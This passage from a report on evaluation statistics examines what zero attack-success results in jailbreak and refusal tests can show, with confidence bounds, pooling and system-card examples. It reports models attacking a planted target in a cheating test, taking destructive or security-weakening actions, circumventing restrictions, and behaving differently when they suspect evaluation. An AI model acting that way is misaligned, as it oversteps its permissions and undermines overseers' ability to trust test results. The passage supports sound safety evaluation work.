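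The pooled rate for Violent Crimes rose to 16.67% under attack, but this doesn't show that the models with zeros on the plain requests became less safe. Across all hazards, the three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. Because the overall gap was 7.57 points, the five larger models must have averaged about zero, and three of them, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps. A large model with no unsafe responses to the plain Violent Crimes requests might have had few or none under attack either.

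A negative gap does not prove robustness, because the models may have failed to follow the attacks. The negative gap for Sexual Content may also be due to chance, because it is smaller than the sampling error of the category's plain rate alone, which is about 3 points if the 192 responses are independent.

Results for each model and hazard would answer some of these questions, but Maple and colleagues withhold them. After consulting member organizations, they decided to publish such sensitive figures only with margins of error. They can't yet calculate those margins properly because the judge provides no measure of its uncertainty. For Indiscriminate Weapons, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than the pooled rate.

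### Testing a difference against zero

Categories A and B used the same number of requests, framings and attempts. Category A had 0 successes in 2,000 attempts and Category B had 60. A tester can use *Fisher's exact test*, which remains valid when a count is zero, to check whether chance could explain the difference. The test holds the total number of successes fixed and calculates how often they would be split at least this unevenly if the category made no difference.

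Applied to attempts, the test gives a p-value of about one in a billion billion. That is far too small, because the test treats the 60 successes as independent, and all of them came from six requests. Counting each request once, attackers broke 0 of 40 requests in Category A and 6 of 40 in Category B. If six of the 80 requests were going to break regardless of category, the chance that all six would be in Category B is

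(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36 × 35) / (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76 × 75) = 1.28%

Doubling this to allow for the opposite result gives p = 0.026, which is moderate evidence for a difference. If attackers had broken only three requests in Category B, p would be 0.24, and with five it would be 0.055.

With 24 requests per hazard category, as in the MLCommons benchmark, a model with no unsafe responses in one category would need at least five in another for p to fall below 0.05. The difference between 0% and 17% (4 of 24) would not be statistically significant at that threshold.

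A p-value also doesn't show how large the difference might be. Many reports would give a ratio, but here that means dividing Category B's 15% by Category A's zero. A common workaround is to add a small constant to both counts. Adding a half gives a ratio of 13 and adding a tenth gives 61, so the ratio depends mostly on the constant. Ratios are also unstable close to zero. Violent Crimes in the MLCommons table rose by a factor of 10.7, but with two fewer unsafe responses to plain requests, the factor would have been 32.

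The difference between the two rates has no such problem. A standard method by Robert Newcombe builds an interval for it from the Wilson interval for each category. If the observed rates are p_A and p_B, the upper Wilson limit for A is u_A and the lower limit for B is l_B, the lower limit for the difference is

(p_B − p_A) − √[(p_B − l_B)² + (u_A − p_A)²]

The upper limit uses the other two Wilson limits in the same way.

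| Broken requests (A, B), 40 each | Fisher's p | Difference | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | −8.8 to 8.8 |
| 0, 3 | 0.24 | 7.5 | −2.5 to 19.9 |
| 0, 6 | 0.026 | 15 | 3.2 to 29.1 |
| 0, 9 | 0.002 | 22.5 | 9.1 to 37.5 |

With six broken requests, Category B's ASR@50 could be 3 to 29 points above Category A's. In the first row, both categories show zero, but their true rates could still differ by almost 9 points in either direction. If a third category had no successes in 400 requests, Category A's true rate could be up to 8.8 points above the third category's but at most 1 point below it. The third category would have the stronger result, although a table of percentages would show both at 0%.

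Counting by request tests whether the difference between categories generalizes to other requests, but it also has to generalize to other framings. Both categories used the same ten framings, so the tester can also compare them framing by framing. If Category B had successes in six of the ten and Category A in none, a sign test, which counts only which category had the higher attack success rate in each framing, gives p = 0.031. If Category B's successes came from only three framings, the other seven would show zeros in both categories, and p would be 0.25.

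All these p-values also assume that the tester chose to compare A with B before seeing the results. A tester who picks out the category with a zero and compares it with ten others has ten chances to find a difference. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons the threshold is 0.5%, and another category would need nine broken requests to establish a difference from zero in 40.

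Wan and colleagues used Holm's version, which applies that strict threshold to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others. Llama 2 had appeared more vulnerable than Llama 3 under one of their judges (p = 0.03), but the difference was not significant after the correction. Hu and colleagues chose three comparisons in advance and widened their intervals to account for all three. Persistence was still higher for sexual content than for self-harm, the closest comparison, by between 2.8 and 23.9 points.

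### Zeros that appear by chance

An evaluation with many categories will often produce a few zeros even if all the categories are equally vulnerable. Suppose there are eleven categories with 24 requests each, and every request has a 5% chance of success. Each category then has a 0.95^24, or 29%, chance of showing no successes. On average, about three of the eleven will show zero, and the chance that at least one does is 98%.

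| True rate in all eleven categories | Average number of zeros, 24 requests each | Average number of zeros, 100 requests each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.6 | 4.0 |
| 2% | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 3.2 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.9 | under 0.001 |

The same tables will usually contain a category that looks bad. If every category has a true rate of 5%, there is a 74% chance that at least one of the eleven will have three or more successes, an observed rate of at least 12.5%. The report would then rank categories from 0% to at least 12.5% even though their true rates are the same.

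The MLCommons benchmark has 88 combinations of model and hazard, each with 24 plain requests. If all the models and all the requests within a hazard had the same rate, we would expect about 14 of the 88 to show zero, based on the published averages. Differences between models would raise that number, and differences between requests would lower it.

Before explaining a particular zero, the tester should check whether the categories differ by more than chance would explain. One way is a permutation test, in which the tester shuffles the category labels among the requests thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled categories differ at least as much as the real ones. Hu and colleagues used 50,000 shuffles for tables with zeros in them, because the usual chi-squared approximation is unreliable when expected counts are small.

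A rougher check compares the spread of the published rates with the spread that sampling alone would produce. If all hazards in the MLCommons data had the same true rate, their published rates for plain requests would have a standard deviation of about 3.0 points, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between responses to the same request. The actual standard deviation is 6.3 points, so the hazards seem to differ when the requests are plain.

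Under attack, each hazard has many more responses, 88 for every request if all eleven attacks went to all eight models. These responses still come from the same 24 requests, so with the same correlation, sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, close to the observed 2.5. The order of the hazards under attack, with Child Sexual Exploitation lowest and Intellectual Property highest, may therefore reflect only chance in which requests the reviewers picked. The differences would be more convincing if the correlation were much lower than 0.1.

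### Partial pooling

Testing each category separately ignores information about typical rates from the other categories. *A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2023) describes three approaches. *No pooling* analyses each group using only its own data. *Complete pooling* combines all the data and loses the differences between groups. *Partial pooling* estimates each group separately but pulls the estimates towards the overall average.

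The size of the pull depends on two variances. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) assumes that true group values have mean μ and variance τ², and that the observed value Z for a group has sampling variance σ². The pooled estimate is

μ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (Z − μ)

If a group has little data, σ² is large and the estimate moves most of the way to the average. If the groups differ widely, τ² is large and each estimate stays close to its group's data.

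In the earlier MLCommons figures for plain requests, sampling explains 3.0² of the observed variance of 6.3², so the fraction in the formula is about 0.78. If σ is the same for all hazards, the estimate for Violent Crimes rises from 1.56% to about 3.7%. Under attack, sampling explains all of the observed variance, so the estimate of τ² is zero and every hazard gets the overall rate of 18.65%.

The formula doesn't work for a category with no successes if the tester estimates σ² from that category's own results. The estimate of σ² is then zero, just as the textbook error bars have zero width. This makes the fraction 1, so the category's estimated success rate stays at exactly 0%, however few requests it had.

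A statistical model of the counts avoids this problem. Suppose the share of requests on which the attack succeeds varies between categories according to a Beta(2, 18) distribution, which has a mean of 10%. A tester would normally estimate the 2 and 18 from all the categories. This distribution adds 20 imaginary requests to each category, with the attack succeeding on two of them, so a category with k successes in n requests gets the estimate (2 + k)/(20 + n).

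| Result | Estimate after pooling | 95% upper bound alone | 95% upper bound after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 8.0% | 45% | 18% |
| 0 of 24 | 4.5% | 11.7% | 10.6% |
| 0 of 40 | 3.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% |
| 0 of 400 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.1% |

Category A's estimate becomes 3.3%, and Category B's falls from 15% to 13.3%. The four categories with zero successes are no longer tied, because the estimates for those with fewer requests move further from zero. Pooling lowers the upper bound for the smallest category, where most of the information comes from the other categories. It raises the upper bound for the largest, because the other categories make a very low rate look unlikely.

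Medical statisticians face the same choice when a trial covers several forms of a disease. *Overlapping Indices for Dynamic Information Borrowing in Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2023) reanalyses a trial of the drug imatinib in ten kinds of sarcoma. Two kinds had no responses, but one had only three patients and the other only two. Across the trial, 28 of 169 patients (17%) responded. At that rate, even a group of three would have no responses 58% of the time, so neither zero is a reason to give up on the drug for that cancer.

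Pooling can also reduce false alarms when a tester makes many comparisons, but each category's estimate then depends partly on data from the others. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) checked nine cells of a language model evaluation for a meaningful effect. When analysed separately, six cells were clear and three were undecided. After partial pooling, all nine were clear. The three undecided cells had no new data, so their verdicts depend on the assumption that they resemble the other six.

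### When pooling erases a real zero

According to the sarcoma study, the usual model puts all subgroups in one pool, which can distort the estimates for those with low response rates. Pooling the categories of a refusal evaluation this way assumes that, before seeing the results, the tester has no reason to expect any category to differ from the rest. Statisticians call such categories *exchangeable*.

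Suppose Category A is weapons, and the developer has added a filter that blocks only weapons requests, under any framing. Category A's true rate is then effectively zero, whatever the rates in the other categories. The pooled model's estimate would still be 3.3%, because a beta distribution assigns no probability to a rate of exactly zero. More requests would lower the estimate but never bring it to zero. The filtered category would also lower the average and make the other categories look safer than they are.

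Regression models behave similarly. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) predicts attack success from the harm category, the attack technique, the language and other features. In an ordinary regression of this kind, the estimated effect for a category with no successes goes to minus infinity. The study uses a Bayesian version, whose priors can keep this estimate finite. The estimated gap between a category with no successes and the others then depends largely on the prior.

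One remedy is to give the model a separate term for categories with a known filter, so that they are pooled only with each other. Another is to add a point mass at zero, as Zhang and colleagues did for requests, so that some categories can have a rate of exactly zero. Suppose the tester gives each category a 10% chance of having a barrier that makes its rate zero, and uses the Beta(2, 18) distribution for the rest. Seeing zero successes in 40 attempts raises that chance to 53%, and seeing zero in 400 raises it to 98%.

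These probabilities depend on the shape of the distribution as well as its average. Beta(0.5, 4.5) also has an average of 10%, but it puts many more categories close to zero. The same two results then raise the chance of a barrier to only 26% and 52%, because an ordinary category with a very low rate could also easily produce them. With only eleven categories, the tester can't estimate the shape well.

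The tester therefore has to choose which categories to pool based on something other than their results, such as a list of the developer's filters or a test with the filters switched off. Removing categories because they scored zero would undo the benefit of pooling, since it would remove chance zeros along with real ones.

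## What a safety report should claim from a zero

Most readers encounter a zero in a *system card*, the document in which a developer describes a new model's training, tests and risks. The zeros in recent cards are based on very different amounts of evidence.

### Perfect scores in recent system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether the model cheats when given the chance. OpenAI gave the model extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier target in the surrounding infrastructure. A well-behaved model should leave that target alone. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never attacked it. OpenAI cautions that this zero does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real-world settings, because the test covers only two planted services in one unusual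 kind of task. On September 9, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a broader note that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

This test concerns the model's own conduct, not harmful requests from users, but the reasoning is the same. Sol is a positive control because its high rate shows that the test can detect the behaviour.

Other zeros in the card have less support. OpenAI also measured how often its models caused unintended harm in simulated office work, with and without a policy on when to ask the user for approval.

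| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Security weakening | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

OpenAI gives these results without task counts or intervals. For service disruption, Astra scored zero without the policy and 0.3% with it. A policy meant to increase caution probably didn't create the problem, so the first figure looks like a sampling zero.

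A rounded rate of 0.3% also requires at least 286 tasks, because one failure in fewer tasks would round to 0.4% or more. If the test without the policy had about 286 independent tasks, the upper bound on Astra's rate of service disruption would be 1.0%, and a model with Sol's 0.8% rate would score zero about 10% of the time. The zero for security weakening is much stronger evidence of an improvement, since Sol's rate in that category would have produced about 23 failures. With more than 2,000 tasks, a reported 0.0% could include a failure, because one in 2,001 rounds down to zero.

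To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI used a fixed set of adversarial prompts about biological, violent and cybersecurity risks, and reported the share the model refused, with 95% confidence intervals. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. A second test used attackers that adapt over several turns, and OpenAI plotted how often the model withstood all n attacks, which is 1 − ASR@n. OpenAI ran both tests without the production filters, so zero attack success in either would describe only the model without those filters.

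A score close to 100% can also leave considerable risk from repeated attempts. On one test of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads, Astra resisted 99.79% of the time. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have a 3.1% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. In a separate test with 1,810 attacks, the estimated success rate over 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5%.

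Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows how much a result can depend on the form of the test. In single-turn tests, the model gave harmless responses slightly less often than Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. When tested as an agent on security tasks, without the production safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic evaluated. A zero on single chat messages about hacking would therefore be weak evidence of how the same model behaves as an agent.

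Anthropic also states that it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak" for the model's cyber safeguards. This is the result of a search, so its strength as evidence depends on how likely the search was to find such a jailbreak if one existed.

Changing category boundaries can also create or remove zeros. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of an appendix to the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic added a category for illegal substances, separated suicide and self-harm from disordered eating, and merged two child safety evaluations. Splitting Category A into two categories of 20 requests would turn its single zero into two and raise the upper bound on the share of requests that break within 50 attempts from 7.2% to 13.9% for each half.

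Developers tend to replace tests on which their models score almost perfectly. OpenAI introduced its Production Benchmarks in earlier cards because its Standard evaluations had become "relatively saturated". The new prompts represent difficult conversations from real use, including cases that existing models handled badly. OpenAI also dropped two prompt injection tests from the Astra card because they were saturated. Harder tests are better at telling models apart, but their scores can't be multiplied by the number of real users to predict failures. OpenAI warns that error rates on the Production Benchmarks do not represent average traffic.

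### How low the rate has to be

Category A's upper bound of 0.15% allows up to 1,500 successes in a million harmful requests. A developer might tolerate 1,500 insulting messages, but not 1,500 working plans for a weapon.

If a category receives V harmful requests and the developer would accept at most T successes, the success rate must be below T/V. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 3V/T independent attempts with no successes.

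| Harmful requests per year | Successes the developer would accept | Highest acceptable rate | Attempts needed, all failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.001% | About 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% | About 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.0001% | About 3 million |

To show that at most one success is expected in use, the tester needs about three times as many attempts as the category will receive in use. Testers can rarely run that many for a severe and popular category. The developer then has to rely on other evidence, such as an identified barrier, or on monitoring that would catch a success soon after it happens.

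The calculation assumes that users send the same mix of requests and framings as the tester. If the requests are new and attempts are correlated at ρ = 0.3, the bound is 2.3%, which would allow 23,000 successes in a million attempts instead of 1,500.

A successful attack does not always lead to harm. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting compliance separately from the severity of the harm and the likelihood that someone carries out the task. They cite a proposal that this likelihood falls as the task takes more resources. Few people who obtain a weapon design could build the weapon, but one who did could do more damage than many thousands of abusive messages.

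### What the "Excellent" grade would take

MLCommons also runs AILuminate, a safety benchmark that uses prompts without jailbreaks. Its highest grade, "Excellent", requires at most 0.1% violating responses. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets that limit takes 2,995 independent responses without a violation, since ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 is about 2,994.2.

Many existing tests could not provide that much, even with a perfect result. Maple and colleagues describe AILuminate as having more than 24,000 prompts in each language, covering twelve hazard categories.

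| Test with no violations | Responses | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One hazard in the jailbreak benchmark, plain requests | 24 | 11.7% |
| The same hazard under all eleven attacks | 264 | 1.1% |
| All eleven hazards under all eleven attacks | 2,904 | 0.103% |
| One hazard in AILuminate, if 24,000 prompts are divided equally | 2,000 | 0.15% |

The third row just misses the threshold, even when its 2,904 responses are counted as independent. Those responses come from only 264 requests, and if the eleven versions of each request are correlated at ρ = 0.3, the bound rises to 0.41%. The last row also overstates what an official test provides, because MLCommons keeps some of the prompts as a public practice set.

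If a tester compares the observed rate with the threshold without calculating a bound, a system whose true violation rate is above the threshold can pass by luck. With a threshold of 0.1%, a system with a true rate of 0.2% would pass about 24% of tests with 2,000 responses.

Requiring zero violations makes it more likely that a system that deserves the grade will be denied it. A system with a true violation rate of 0.05% is below the 0.1% limit, but it would get through 2,995 responses without a violation only 22% of the time. A larger test can allow some violations and still support the same claim. With 17,000 responses and up to ten violations allowed, the same system would pass about 76% of the time, while a system exactly at the 0.1% limit would pass less than 5% of the time.

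The judge must also be very accurate. If it wrongly flags one safe response in a thousand, a system that never violates the standard has only a 5% chance of producing 2,995 responses with none flagged. If the judge catches only 83.6% of violations, as the MLCommons ensemble did, the tester needs about 3,580 clean responses instead of 2,995.

### Claims and the evidence they need

This table lists several claims a report can make about Category A. The later ones need different kinds of evidence, which more attempts of the same kind can't supply.

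| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does Category A have it? |
|---|---|---|
| No success in this test | Number of requests, framings and attempts, and the definition of success | Yes |
| Rate below 0.15% for these 400 prompts | An exact bound and a judge with very few misses | Yes, once the tester has checked the judge |
| At most 7.2% of requests of this kind break within 50 attempts in these framings | Requests sampled from a described larger set | Only if the 40 requests are such a sample |
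| The search would probably have found a usable weakness | Positive controls of similar difficulty and a strong search | No |
| A barrier with an identified cause | Tests that rule out other causes, and correct predictions for new framings | No |

OpenAI's result on the planted target supports the first claim, and the comparison with Sol provides some evidence for the fourth. Anthropic's statement about critical-severity jailbreaks, taken alone, supports only the first.

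The claims also differ in what would refute them. If an attack succeeded with an eleventh framing, the first three claims would be unaffected because they cover only the ten framings tested. The success would cast doubt on the fourth claim, and it would refute the fifth if the supposed cause should have stopped that framing. "The model cannot be jailbroken in Category A" is a stronger claim than all five, and no finite test could establish it.

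Any claim about ordinary use also assumes the model behaves the same way outside the test. Compared with other recent Claude models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often said they suspected they were being evaluated, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes the two models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

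Tests could make a model look either safer or less safe than it is in real use. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report on an OpenAI article from December 2026, describes a study in which models that reason a lot about how they will be graded followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. Refusal tests may still overstate a model's safety, because a long series of blatantly harmful requests is easy to recognise as a test.

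### Where to spend the next attempts

Suppose the tester can run another 2,000 attempts. Category B is known to fail, and at a 3% success rate, a million requests would produce 30,000 successes. At Category A's upper bound, the same number of requests would produce 1,500. Even at that bound, a success in Category A would have to be 20 times as harmful as one in Category B for the two categories to cause equal harm.

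This is a strong reason to fix Category B. The developer already knows enough to act, so there is less reason to test it further before the fix. More attempts become useful once the developer has changed the safeguards, and they should use new requests, since a patch might cover only the six that got through before.

More testing of Category A makes sense if a success would change a decision, such as whether to release the model. In the earlier example with a 50% prior chance of a weakness, another 2,000 repeats of the same ten framings would have about a 4% chance of producing the first success, compared with about 17% for ten new framings.

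If Category A covers a catastrophic harm, the tester should therefore use the attempts to test new framings. If it covers a mild harm, an attack success rate of at most 0.15% is probably good enough, and the tester should use the attempts to check the fix in Category B.

In both cases, it is worth keeping an inexpensive check of about 300 attempts on Category A at every release, even after models score perfectly on it. If a new version's attack success rate has risen to 1%, 299 independent attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one success. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for high-risk requests after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance.

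OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes combining both kinds of testing, by rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and searching for new ones with its latest automated attackers. According to the Ukrainian report on OpenAI's later article, the results of such searches depend on the methods, access and resources of whoever conducts them, and do not show how often a problem occurs in real use.

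### The minimum record

An appendix by Nguyen and colleagues lists the records another researcher would need to check an attack success rate and repeat the evaluation. They don't claim that all of these records are available now.

| Part of the record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Success and aggregation | What counts as a success, whether the rate counts responses or requests, and how the tester averages across categories |
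| Requests | Text, source, category, selection rules, and the policy that makes each request harmful |
| Target and attacks | Versions, system instructions, sampling settings, attack code, and what the attacker can see or change |
| Resources | Limits, stopping rules, every prompt and response in order, failed calls and retries |
| Baseline | The same requests without framings, with one attempt and with as many attempts as the attack had |
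| Final judge | Version, instructions, threshold, unreadable outputs, and whether the same judge guided the attack |
| Human labels | Who labelled which responses, how they settled disagreements, and error rates by attack or harm type |
| Uncertainty | Complete repeat runs and the outcome for every request |

Several of these items matter more when the count is zero. Failed calls look like failed attacks if the tester doesn't separate them. If 300 of Category A's 2,000 attempts ended in a software error, only 1,700 tested the target, and the upper bound rises from 0.15% to 0.18%. The baseline shows how often the target refuses the same requests without the framings. If it refuses each plain request all 50 times, the zero doesn't show whether the framings made any difference.

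Naming a model isn't always enough to identify the target of a test. Help Net Security reports that when Claude Fable 5.2's safeguards block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an Opus model responds instead. A tester who sees a harmless answer may therefore be scoring a different model from the one listed in the table.

Refusal behavior can also vary by user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can apply a stricter refusal boundary to users flagged as potentially high risk. An account that sends 2,000 harmful requests might well be flagged, and a zero measured with it would then not apply to ordinary accounts. The record should therefore state what kind of account or access the tester used.

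For Category A, a short public version of this record could read as follows. The details that earlier examples left open are hypothetical.

> The testers sent 40 Category A requests in each of 10 fixed framings, 5 times per framing, and none of the 2,000 attempts succeeded. The target was the May version of the model, with its production filters on and default sampling settings. The testers used a research account exempt from user-level restrictions. A success is a response that gives practical help with the harmful task. For these 400 prompts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt is 0.15% with a perfect judge, or 0.17% if the judge catches 90% of successes. The judge caught all 29 known harmful responses in a check on similar requests, and reviewers found no missed successes in a random sample of 277 responses. If the 40 requests represent the category, the 95% upper bound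 on the share of such requests that would succeed at least once in 50 attempts in these framings is 7.2%. In Category B, the same test succeeded at least once on 6 of 40 requests. Category A requests sent without a framing, 50 times each, also produced no successes. The target answered harmless versions of the requests in only six of the ten framings, so the other four provide little evidence about how it responds to harmful requests. The testers did not use adaptive attacks, long conversations or agents, and they have not identified why the target refused.

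In a summary table, "0 of 2,000 attempts, 0 of 40 requests" takes little more space than "0%" and gives readers the two counts they need to calculate the main bounds.

### What publishing more can cost

Fuller reports can help attackers. Maple and colleagues withhold the MLCommons benchmark's attack prompts, templates, code and detailed settings, and keep the evidence for review by authorised auditors and trusted researchers. Most of the paragraph on Category A could still be published under such a policy, since the number of attempts, the judge's error rate and the upper bounds give an attacker almost nothing to use.

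The framings are more sensitive. An attacker can use a list of failed framings to decide which ideas to skip, and near misses to decide which to develop. An identified cause can be sensitive too, because an attacker would then know which part of the system to get past. A public report can describe framings by broad type and say that the barrier is outside the model without explaining how to trigger or avoid it.

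Publication also makes it easier to tune a model to the test. If Category A's 40 requests become public, a developer may train on them deliberately, or they may enter the training data with other web text. A later zero would then apply to those 40 requests and perhaps few others. Testers keep attack sets secret partly to prevent this, and AILuminate separates public practice prompts from private official ones, which serves a similar purpose. A tester can look for tuning by comparing a model's results on public and hidden requests. If a new model broke on none of 40 published requests and six of 40 comparable hidden ones, Fisher's test would again give p = 0.026.

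But outsiders can't find mistakes in requests they can't see. Chouldechova and colleagues had to read the "Political Activities" requests to show that most did not clearly break OpenAI's policy. Nguyen and colleagues print all 50 of their plain requests, but these come from a dataset that was already public, so attackers gain little. A tester with new requests could publish a random sample from each category and keep the rest private.

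Outside assessors can check the parts of an evaluation that developers don't publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and rules for publication. Assessors with this access could read the failed responses behind a zero and try their own framings, but the public would still have to trust their account of records it can't see.
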